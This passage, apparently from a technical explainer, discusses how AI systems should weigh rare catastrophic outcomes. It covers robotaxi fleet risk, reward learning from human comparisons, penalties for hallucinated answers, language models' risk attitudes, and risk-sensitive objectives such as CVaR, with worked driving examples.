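With a correlation of ρ = 0.01 between trips, the standard deviation of the total return over 1,000 trips rises from about 570 to about 1,890. The average return per trip is then only as reliable as the average over 91 independent trips, and adding more trips could never make it more reliable than the average over 100 independent ones. This weakens Thoma's argument that risk neutrality almost certainly gives better results overall, at least for a fleet whose trips are correlated in this way.

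If the designer adds up returns across the fleet, expected return ranks 100 scattered crashes the same as a 10% chance of 1,000 crashes at once. A city with limited ambulances would probably prefer the scattered crashes. A reward function that scores each car separately cannot express this preference, because the harm from one crash depends on how many others happen at the same time. Cars also affect each other. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) notes that a designer who looks at all the cars together can ask which driving styles are safest for everybody, whereas a designer who looks at one car has to treat the behaviour of the others as fixed.

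### Judging one crash at a time

Many robotaxi companies aim for a "positive risk balance", meaning that their cars cause less harm overall than human drivers would. The argument for this standard is that if robotaxis halve the number of deaths, thousands of people survive who would otherwise have died, even though nobody can name them. If the cars were refused because of a few shocking crashes, those people would die.

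In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman regards a positive risk balance (less harm overall than human drivers cause) as necessary but predicts that it will not win public acceptance. He expects people to ask after each serious crash whether they would have avoided it, and to give the cars almost no credit for crashes that never happened. Most drivers think they are better than average, which makes this test even harder to pass.

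His main example is a crash involving a Cruise robotaxi. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped, then dragged her along the road while pulling over. Koopman finds five faults in how the car and its support team responded, including accelerating towards a crosswalk with someone in it and failing to call the emergency services. He guesses that people will find the dragging hardest to forgive, because no reasonable human driver would have done it.

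Koopman also imagines robotaxis cutting annual deaths from 40,000 to 40, with all 40 so horrific that they would look malicious if a human had caused them. He doubts this will happen, and accepts that the public may become more forgiving if data eventually show robotaxis to be 10 or 100 times safer. He bases his prediction on his reading of news coverage and declining trust, and gives no survey of how people would weigh such a trade-off.

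A designer could treat the public's reaction as a preference about outcomes and give a lower value to crashes that a careful human would have avoided. Expected return can represent this, but to reverse Koopman's example, each of the 40 deaths would have to count for more than 1,000 ordinary road deaths. If people instead give no credit for avoided crashes, they will rank a world without robotaxis above one in which robotaxis occasionally kill, however many lives the cars save.

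## How does the problem appear in the training and grading of language models?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answers so many questions that some of its answers will do harm. Its developers have to decide how many useful answers make up for one harmful one. In practice, they often let a formula derive that number from people's comparisons of single answers.

### Scores from comparisons

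Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it in a second stage called post-training. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Labellers pick the better of two answers to the same question, and the developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers with a high average score.

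The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the chance that a labeller prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

The predicted share of labellers who prefer A depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 95% for a gap of 3. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

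The curve is almost flat when the gap is large, so comparisons give little information about how bad a severe outcome is. In the driving example, arriving returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and crashing returns −50. The model predicts that about 1 labeller in 22,000 will prefer staying parked to arriving, and that practically none will prefer crashing to staying parked. A developer who collects 1,000 comparisons of each pair will probably see no exceptions, and the same would be true if a crash returned −10 or −99,990. Those two values imply crash thresholds of 1 in 2 and 1 in 10,000. The threshold depends on the ratio between the two gaps. When labellers are unanimous, the fit keeps improving as the gaps widen, so the ratio depends on details such as when the developer stops training.

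If labellers disagree, the scores settle, but they may imply a threshold that nobody chose. Suppose people ask a model about drug doses, and it can give the right dose, decline to answer or give a dangerous dose. If 95% of labellers prefer the right dose to no answer, and 99.75% prefer no answer to the dangerous dose, the gaps between the scores are about 3 and 6. Answering then has a higher average score than declining as long as fewer than 1 in 3 answers are dangerous. That threshold comes from how often labellers disagreed with each other or clicked the wrong button, not from any risk they agreed to.

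Careless clicks alone can even determine the threshold. Suppose the labellers agree about all three pairs, but 1% of their clicks are random. Half of those clicks are wrong, so each pair shows 99.5% agreement. If labellers compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put declining exactly halfway between the right dose and the dangerous one. The threshold is then 1 in 2, whether the dangerous dose causes a headache or death.

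### What comparisons can determine

The error rate would be informative if people made mistakes the way the formula predicts. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what a learner could infer from unlimited data of several kinds. In the table, "noisy" means that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and a "fragment" is any stretch of a trajectory.

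| Unlimited comparisons | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy, between fragments | rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy, between whole trajectories | potential-based shaping, and rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach |
| Noiseless, between fragments | at least the scale and rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments, everything about the possible rewards except their order and which are positive, zero or negative |
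| Noiseless, between lotteries over whole trajectories | the scale, potential-based shaping, and rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach |

(The shaping in the table gives every starting state the same Φ, so it does not affect the ranking of lotteries.)

Labellers who make mistakes can reveal how far apart two outcomes are in value, whereas perfect labellers reveal only the order. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people err more often when two outcomes are close in value, so their error rate measures the gap. But Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise, including random clicks, lack this property. Real data sets are also finite, and measuring a gap of 10 from its error rate would take hundreds of thousands of comparisons of the same pair.

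Asking labellers to compare lotteries solves the problem in principle, because whatever their answers leave undetermined doesn't affect how lotteries are ranked. It can also take far fewer questions. Suppose labellers compare staying parked with a drive that has a 10% chance of crashing. If a crash returns −50, the drive has an expected return of 4, and the formula predicts that 98% of labellers will choose it. If a crash returns −99,990, the formula predicts that practically nobody will. Ten answers would tell these two values apart, whereas thousands of comparisons between outcomes that are certain would not. A developer could likewise ask labellers to choose between a model that declines every question about doses and one that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 questions. Labellers would still have the usual trouble with small probabilities, and some of their answers might not fit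 any utility function.

Developers can also infer rewards from an expert's behaviour, but this leaves the rewards even less certain. In a town where 10% of drives end in a crash, rewards of 10 for arriving and −50 for crashing average 4, and so do rewards of 5 and −5. An expert who sets out in that town could have either reward function. In a town where 40% of drives crash, the first pair averages −14 and the second 1, so a car maximising the first would stay at home and a car maximising the second would set out. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances differ between two environments, a reward function that fits the first environment perfectly can imply any average reward in the second.

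Some researchers train language models to avoid bad outcomes more strongly than maximising the average score would require, as in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025). Such training can make a model more careful with a given set of scores, but it cannot restore the difference between a headache and a death if the scores no longer distinguish them.

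### Judging the clip or the decision

For robots and games, labellers usually compare short clips of behaviour. Most researchers have assumed that people compare the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object with an example. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

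They propose that people compare regret, which measures how far the agent's actions fall short of the best ones:

regret = sum over the clip of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

Here V*(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. The chance of preferring one clip to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with negative regret as the score.

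Whether people judge clips of behaviour by regret or by total reward affects what their choices show about risky actions. In one example, a safe action always earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning 11. The risky action is better on average, but would be worse if the win were 9. People who compare total reward without error rank winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing in both cases, so their choices can't show which action is better. People who compare regret prefer both clips of the risky action when the win is 11, even the one that ends in a loss, and prefer the safe clip when the win is 9.

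Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function whose best policies are correct. This does not guarantee that the reward function gives the correct crash threshold. Without noise, labellers would give the same answers whether the win was 11 or 1,000. Likewise, if they prefer staying parked to a drive with a 10% chance of crashing, their answers set an upper limit on the value of a crash but no lower limit.

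The regret account is also demanding for labellers, because someone who thinks a drive was worth the risk has to prefer a clip in which the car sets out and crashes to one in which it stays at home. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the researcher asks them.

To compare the two accounts, the researchers taught people a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. After excluding participants who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, where lower is better and a coin toss scores 0.69. The difference is modest, roughly that between giving people's actual answers a probability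 of 57% and 54%.

Nothing in the game happened by chance, so the experiment does not show how people judge gambles. The researchers also excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This is a sensible check on attention, but it removes the rare slips that the Bradley–Terry formula uses to estimate how bad a collision is.

With enough of these preferences, both accounts led to nearly optimal driving, but with small samples the regret account did so more often. Another gap in the summed-reward account is that adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change its predictions for clips of equal length, even though it can change which policy is best. In the best-known work on language models, each clip is a single step, so the comparisons also contain no information about the discount factor.

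Regret assumes that labellers know what the best action is. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) drops this assumption and scores each clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of its rewards plus V(s), the labeller's own, possibly wrong, estimate of what will follow from the final state s. Suppose a passenger dislikes clips of a car on the motorway. They may think crashes are worse than other people do, or they may wrongly believe that crashes are common on motorways. If the cause is the false belief, a learner that uses regret and the true crash rate would wrongly infer that the passenger has an unusually strong dislike of crashes. A learner that uses bootstrapped return can instead put the false belief into V and leave the reward unchanged.

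Marklund and Van Roy tested this on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One believed that the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite one. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the simulated choices followed the assumed formula exactly. It learned faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place, because the estimates of what follows then cancel out.

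They also argue that labellers can compare long trajectories instead of lotteries. For example, a labeller could compare 20,000 days at home with 20,000 trips, one of which ends in a crash. A labeller who finds the two records equally good has a crash threshold of 1 in 20,000, which we learn without asking about probabilities. However, nobody can watch 20,000 trips, and a fatal crash would end the record early. The argument also assumes that some reward function fits the person's preferences over lotteries. Samuelson's colleague refused one bet but wanted 100, which suggests that people may judge a long record differently from a single gamble.

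### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

When a question has a known answer, developers can grade a model without asking labellers. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance of being right is q, the expected score is q for answering and 0 for declining. Guessing someone's birthday therefore has a higher expected score than declining, even with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

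In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence, persist because of this grading. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Of ten popular tests they checked, nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which admitting ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

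The remedy is to make errors cost more than silence. If a wrong answer loses λ points, answering has an expected score of q − λ(1 − q), which is above zero when q > λ/(1 + λ). A grader who wants answers only above a confidence of t sets λ/(1 + λ) equal to t, which gives

λ = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) This is the crash equation with a right answer in place of arriving, "I don't know" in place of staying parked and an error in place of a crash. Answering and saying "I don't know" have the same expected score when the chance of being right is t, so the crash threshold, here the highest acceptable chance of error, is 1 − t. In ordinary grading, t is 0, so "I don't know" never has a higher expected score than answering, however likely an error is.

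Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state t in the instructions for each question, as some school exams state their penalties. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold one under others. If the penalty is stated, a single model can adjust its answers and score best under all of them. They also want this scoring in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence next to many that reward guessing.

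OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The results show how much the grading matters.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone, although it makes almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the order. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, so a model that always said "I don't know" would score higher than both.

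### Limits of a penalty for errors

A penalty can help only if a model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects that calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, does not address errors that come from a false picture of the world. Suppose a model is 95% confident about answers that are right only half the time. With t = 0.9, it will answer and lose an average of 4 points per question.

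Part of the problem also comes from missing knowledge rather than poor incentives. Kalai and colleagues show that the first stage of training produces errors even when the training text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after that stage. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that their analysis names both causes but doesn't separate them empirically. It is therefore unclear how many hallucinations better grading would remove.

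Experiments suggest that language models have some usable sense of their own uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o got 63.7% of multiple-choice questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, its confidence was a much better predictor of whether it did than the question's difficulty, even though nobody had given the model a threshold for abstaining. But a model's wording doesn't reliably show readers this uncertainty. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers it examined. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%.

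A single penalty also treats all errors alike, so a wrong birthday and a dangerous dose both lose t/(1 − t) points. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the question, the application and the user.

### Training models to abstain

Penalties for wrong answers are easier to add to a test than to use in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt by Wu and others, who stated a random confidence target p in each prompt and gave wrong answers a reward of −p/(1 − p). The model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the target, a failure the paper attributes to the learning algorithm.

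The algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers and four abstentions, and an abstention earns 0. If an error earns −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so errors end up at −1 and abstentions at +1. If an error earns −9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, which gives the same results. The division removes the size of the penalty, much as clipping rewards does. The size affects the results only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and these were rare.

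He and colleagues leave out the division. To keep the largest penalties from dominating, they also gradually shrink the rewards for high targets until a right answer earns 1 − p and a wrong one −p. This multiplies all the rewards for a given target by the same number, so answering still has the higher expected reward exactly when the chance of being right is above p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same scale, and warns that such a rule gives a model an incentive to abstain at the right times but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately.

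With these changes, a small model responded to the target. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstentions across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models from the earlier methods barely changed. However, the small model's accuracy was still below the 90% target. At that target an error loses 9 points, so the model lost about 0.9 points per answer on average and would have scored better by never answering.

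### How language models choose between gambles

Language models increasingly make decisions for people, so how they handle risk matters too. Training a model to maximise its average score does not by itself make it risk-neutral about money or time. If graders prefer cautious financial advice, for example, the model with the highest average score will give cautious advice.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured these attitudes by offering models a sure number of tokens or an even chance of 20 tokens or none. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 and offered each choice 50 times. The point at which a model switches is its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as equal to the gamble. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, so it would give up about a quarter of the average payoff to avoid the gamble. The figure was 9.29 for GPT-5.1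 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. (The average payoff is 10, but the sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that switches between 9 and 10 scores about 9.5.)

They conclude that newer models are more consistent because they are more likely to calculate expected values and choose the option with the higher one. Many of these models do this whatever the payoff is, and take surprisingly little account of legal or moral constraints in the scenario. This repeats the mistake of treating minutes or dollars as utilities. A user who would refuse an even chance of doubling or losing their savings may get an assistant that treats the bet as fair.

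Anthropic's models were an exception. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Opus 5 was also less steady. Its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens between runs, compared with less than 0.04 for the three other leading models in the test, and it moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the model saw the choices together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 "more stable", but a higher figure on this measure means less stability.)

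A model may also avoid a gamble because it misjudges the danger, not because it dislikes risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) measures risk attitude separately from judgement of danger, and finds that most models are roughly as cautious relative to other models on one task as on very different ones. Developers may be able to change these attitudes, since *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports success in steering them.

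A model's choices on 50/50 bets over tokens are a poor guide to how it would treat rare disasters. Mikaelson and colleagues note that they did not test very small chances of extreme results. They add that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. A model that values a sure 9.5 tokens as highly as their 50/50 bet could still have almost any crash threshold.

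## Which other objectives rank lotteries more cautiously, and at what cost?

A designer can make a car more cautious, without changing the value of a crash, by having it maximise something other than expected return. The new objective can either give bad returns more weight or limit how often they happen. In the standard example, a drive has a 90% chance of returning 10 and a 10% chance of returning −50. Its expected return is 4, so an agent that maximises expected return prefers it to staying parked, which returns 0.

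### Three objectives that give bad returns more weight

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share α of cases. The worst 20% of drives consists of equal numbers of crashes and safe arrivals, so its average is −20. For any α of at least 0.1, the worst cases include all the crashes, and arrivals make up the rest:

CVaR = [0.1 × (−50) + (α − 0.1) × 10] / α = 10 − 6/α.

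CVaR is 0 when α is 0.6, so an agent that averages over less than the worst 60% of cases stays parked. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, 4. When α is 0.1 or less, CVaR is −50, and better outcomes on the other 90% of drives can't raise it.

The entropic objective passes the return G through an exponential function before averaging, then converts the result back into points:

−(1/θ) × ln E[e^(−θG)].

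Here E means the average over the lottery, and a larger θ means more caution. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) traces the use of this objective in sequential decisions to Howard and Matheson in 1972. Driving ties with staying parked when 0.9e^(−10θ) + 0.1e^(50θ) = 1. This happens at about θ = 0.0185, where the two terms are about 0.748 and 0.252, and the agent stays parked at any higher θ. For small θ, the objective is close to the mean minus θ/2 times the variance. With a variance of 324, this approximation puts the tie at θ = 0.0247, which is a third too high because variance doesn't depend on whether the extreme result is good or bad.

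The third objective is the mean minus k standard deviations, which is closely related to the mean–variance rule that Harry Markowitz proposed for investors in 1952. The standard deviation of the drive is √(0.9 × 6² + 0.1 × 54²), or 18, so the drive's score is 4 − 18k and the agent stays parked when k is above about 0.22.

A standard deviation also counts unusually high returns as risk. Suppose a lottery has a 10% chance of returning 10 and otherwise returns 0. It can't turn out worse than staying parked, but with k = 0.5 it scores 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the agent turns it down. CVaR and the entropic objective never have this problem because both belong to a family that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe as monotone, meaning that improving some of a lottery's results can't lower its score.

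Unlike α and k, θ depends on the units of reward. A designer who doubles every reward must halve θ to get the same choices as before.

### A cap on the chance of a crash

The designer could instead keep expected return and forbid any policy that crashes too often. A cap of 1% rules out always driving, which crashes 10% of the time, but allows driving occasionally. An agent that sets out with probability p crashes with probability 0.1p and has an expected return of 4p. The cap allows p to be as high as 0.1, for an expected return of 0.4. The car then stays parked nine mornings out of ten on average, but each drive still has a 10% risk of crashing.

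The agent does not need to choose at random. If it snows one morning in ten, and driving is dangerous only in snow, the car can drive through every snowstorm and still meet the cap on average. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the cap to each trip, given the weather that morning, so that the car stays home whenever it snows.

A common way to solve a problem with a cap is to deduct an extra penalty λ for each crash and adjust λ until the agent meets the cap. This λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises

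4p − λ(0.1p − 0.01).

The agent always drives if λ is below 40 and never drives if λ is above 40. At exactly 40, every p gives the same score, 0.4. The multiplier is therefore 40, which lowers the value of a crash from −50 to −90, where driving ties with staying parked. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best expected return rises as the cap loosens, so raising the cap from 1% to 2% increases that return by 40 × 0.01, from 0.4 to 0.8.

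Although the cap and the penalty are linked in this way, they rank policies differently. If a crash is worth −90, the policies of never driving, driving one morning in ten and always driving all tie. Under the cap, driving one morning in ten ranks first, never driving second and always driving last. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce the ranking under a constraint of this kind unless the constraint makes no real difference, for example because every policy meets it.

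The two also respond differently when the trip becomes more important. Suppose the passenger urgently needs medicine, and arriving is worth 100 instead of 10. With a crash scored at −90, driving now has an average return of 81, so the car drives. Under the cap, the car still drives only one morning in ten, and the multiplier rises to 850.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about a mining company with contracts to deliver ore. A designer could treat the contracts as constraints that the agent must never break, but the managers might be willing to break one if the possible gain were large enough. A strict constraint suits a limit that is fixed, such as a legal one.

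### Plans that the agent later abandons

Suppose that, on the evening before a trip, the chance of a storm the next morning is 50%. The car is certain to arrive if the morning is clear. In a storm, it can either stay parked or drive with a 10% chance of crashing. The agent maximises CVaR with α = 0.5, which is the average return over the worst half of cases.

In the evening, a plan to drive whatever the weather has a 5% chance of a crash and a 95% chance of arriving, so its worst half averages (0.05 × (−50) + 0.45 × 10)/0.5 = 4. If the agent plans to stay parked in a storm, the worst half consists entirely of mornings at home and averages 0, so the agent plans to drive. If the storm comes and the agent recalculates CVaR, driving has a 10% chance of a crash and scores (0.1 × (−50) + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = −2. Staying parked scores 0, so the agent abandons its plan and stays parked.

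| When the agent decides | Drive in a storm | Stay parked in a storm |
|---|---|---|
| The evening before | 4 | 0 |
| The morning of the storm | −2 | 0 |

Economists call this time inconsistency. According to *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), the agent is likely either to go back on its earlier decisions or to give up some return to commit itself in advance. The example also violates the independence axiom. The clear morning is equally likely under both plans and ends the same way, so it should not affect what the car does in a storm. Bowling and colleagues state an optional axiom, sequential consistency, that rules out such reversals by requiring that the agent's ranking of what to do after an event stay the same once the event has happened.

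The mean minus k standard deviations can fail in the same way. With k = 0.24, planning the evening before to drive in the storm scores 3.86, against 3.80 for planning not to, but in the morning driving in the storm scores −0.32, against 0 for not driving. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) attributes the inconsistency of mean–variance preferences to the variance, which is not linear in the probabilities. A cap can also cause a reversal; a 5% cap allows the evening plan to drive but rules out driving once the storm has come.

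The entropic objective avoids these problems because it ranks lotteries by the average of an exponential utility function. It therefore satisfies independence and leads to the same choice in the storm in the evening and the morning.

*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) distinguishes three ways to use CVaR over time. A precommitted agent works out the best plan once and keeps to it, so it drives in the storm. A "fixed" agent applies the same α at each decision, so it may change its mind. A nested agent works backwards, applying CVaR at each stage to the value of the next. It would stay parked in the storm, which is worth 0, and a clear morning is worth 10, so its CVaR at the start is 0, the worse half of those two outcomes. Because it works backwards, it expects from the start to stay parked in a storm, and it still chooses to when the storm comes.

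*Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes* (Shen, Stannat and Obermayer, 2011) develops a general theory of nested objectives, which replace the average at every stage with a measure of risk. Standard algorithms can still work backwards through the stages. But applying caution at every stage can make the overall result far more cautious than intended. Suppose a route has ten traffic lights, each with an even chance of delaying the car by a minute. The average delay is 5 minutes, and the worst half of trips averages about 6.2. A nested objective with α = 0.5 treats every light as red and gives a delay of 10 minutes, which occurs on about 1 trip in 1,000.

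### Why some authors accept the loss of independence

A nested score need not measure any tail of the total return. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) treat this as a reason to prefer CVaR of the whole return, even though it makes planning harder. It measures the bad tail of the final return, which they consider closer to how people understand risk in practice.

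Buchak's defence of risk aversion offers philosophical support. CVaR is a special case of her risk-weighted formula, with the risk function

r(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α).

For the drive with α = 0.2, r(0.9) is 0.5, so the formula gives −50 + 0.5 × 60 = −20, as before. If her argument succeeds, maximising CVaR can be rational even though it breaks independence. But this risk function is extreme. With α = 0.1, it gives no weight to an improvement that has a 90% chance of happening, whereas r(p) = p² gives it a weight of 0.81.

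The case for the mean minus k standard deviations is weaker, because it can also reject a lottery that might turn out better than the alternative and never worse. A designer who wants caution without violating the independence axiom can use the entropic objective or, if the stakeholder's answers fit the axioms, change the value assigned to a crash.

### How to train an agent to maximise CVaR

Under CVaR, the best action depends on what the agent has already earned as well as on the current state. Bäuerle and Ott found a way round this in 2011, using a formula that rewrites CVaR in terms of a target b:

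CVaR = the maximum over b of { b − E[max(b − G, 0)]/α }.

For the drive with α = 0.5, the best target b is 10. Only a crash, which has probability 0.1, falls below this target, and it does so by 60 points, so CVaR is 10 − 0.1 × 60/0.5 = −2. Once b is chosen, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall below b, which is an ordinary expected-utility problem if the state includes the running total of rewards.

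An agent that keeps its target also follows its plan. The evening before the possible storm, the best target is 10. In the storm, staying parked falls short of that target by 10 points and driving falls short by only 6 on average, so the agent drives as planned.

Muni and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for tasks with known probabilities. Let z be the running total minus the target, rescaled at each step to allow for the discount factor γ. Let z₋ be the shortfall, which is the size of z if z is negative and 0 otherwise. The steps are:

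1. Make a grid of possible values of z. For every state s, value z and action a, set a score Q(s, z, a) to 0.
2. For each combination, take the reward r for the action and work out the next value, z′ = (r + z)/γ, rounded to the grid.
3. Replace the reward with z₋ − (r + z)₋, the amount by which the action reduces the shortfall.
4. Set Q(s, z, a) to this new reward plus γ times the average, over possible next states s′, of the highest score available at (s′, z′).
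5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the scores hardly change.
6. Choose the starting z that maximises (V − z₋)/α − z, where V is the highest score in the starting state at that z.
7. Act by taking the action with the highest score at the current s and z, then update both.

Only step 6 uses α, so a single run provides policies for every level of caution.

Step 3 is new. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent gets no reward until the end, so it is hard to learn which actions helped. Muni and colleagues also prove that if the scores must stay within fixed limits, as in most practical programs, the older method can converge only to a score of 0 everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another.

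In a test of the algorithm, a robot crossed a grid of cells to reach a goal. It lost 1 point for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and it sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The test used 5,000 values of z and ten random seeds, with 10,000 trips recorded at each level of α from 0.01 to 1. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters. It switched from the corridor along the bottom to a longer, safer route when α was between 0.5 and 0.6. At small α, it had a higher CVaR than the policy that maximised expected return. A second version, which learned from experience instead of known probabilities, gave similar results but was less steady around the switch between routes. The task was small enough for the computer to store every score in a table, which would be impossible for driving a car.

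### Learning the whole spread of returns

For larger tasks, engineers can use distributional reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the spread of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. The network might represent the drive as ten equally likely returns, one of −50 and nine of 10. The agent can calculate many objectives from these. The average of all ten is the expected return of 4, and the average of the lowest two is CVaR at α = 0.2, which is −20.

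To maximise the CVaR of the whole return, an agent needs to keep track of its return so far. The agent in the storm dropped its plan because it instead picked, in each state, the action whose remaining return had the best CVaR. Muni and colleagues cite a proof by Lim and Malik (2022) that the usual distributional methods for CVaR, which choose actions this way, maximise neither the CVaR of the whole return nor the nested version.

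In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) feed the running total into the network along with the state. They also show that this does not turn CVaR into an ordinary reward function, because the best target differs between lotteries (10 for the drive with α = 0.5, but 0 for staying parked). They prove that even with the running total added to the state, no reward function can replace an objective that isn't an expected utility.

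In one experiment, an agent moved around a 4 × 4 grid. A safe cell gave 1 point. A risky cell gave 3, but to reach it the agent had to cross a cell that took away 2 points half the time. The researchers trained 30 agents and ran each one 200 times at each level of α. The agents mostly went to the safe cell when α was small, and chose the risky one more often as α rose.

An agent that maximises CVaR can also give up a lot of expected return for almost no protection. In this grid, the risky route returns about 3 or about 1, so it averages about 2, and its worse result is less than 0.01 points below the safe route's. An agent that considers only the worst half of cases therefore chooses the safe route and halves its expected return.

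Some runs ended with a return of 0, which is a poor result at any α. Small errors in the network's estimates made all the actions look equally good, so the agent wandered at random. Meanwhile, discounting raised the agent's target until no possible return could reach it.

Another experiment used an objective closer to a constraint. The agent had to collect a set number of points as quickly as possible, with a penalty of 50 for each point it fell short. When the requirement was 1 point, the best policy would have finished in at most 8 steps, but the trained agents took 11.6 on average. Although they collected an average of 1.41 points, some runs missed the requirement, and the average shortfall was 0.20.

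Researchers are starting to apply CVaR to rewards learned from people's comparisons. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) does this with a target that shrinks by the amount of each reward the agent collects.

### Few bad cases to learn from

An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.01 learns mainly from the worst 10 of every 1,000 practice trips. If a car crashes once in 40,000 trips, those ten will usually be slow journeys rather than crashes, so the agent may learn to avoid traffic jams. The agent also learns nothing from a new approach that works well if that trip isn't among the worst ten, and it probably won't be. Researchers call this "blindness to success". Muni and colleagues list it and the need for large amounts of data among the problems of methods that adjust a policy directly.

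The learning version of their own algorithm uses its data more fully. After each move, it updates the scores for every value of z, because it can calculate where each one would have led. With 5,000 values, each move produces 5,000 updates. But the agent still can't learn about a crash that never occurred in training.

Rounding z to a grid also has a weaker error guarantee when α is small, which is when CVaR focuses on the rare disasters that lead designers to choose it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and α = 0.01, the proven limit on the error in CVaR is 9,900 times the gap between neighbouring grid values. This limit is a worst case, and in the crater task the upper and lower estimates converged as the grid became finer.

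### One setting for every risk

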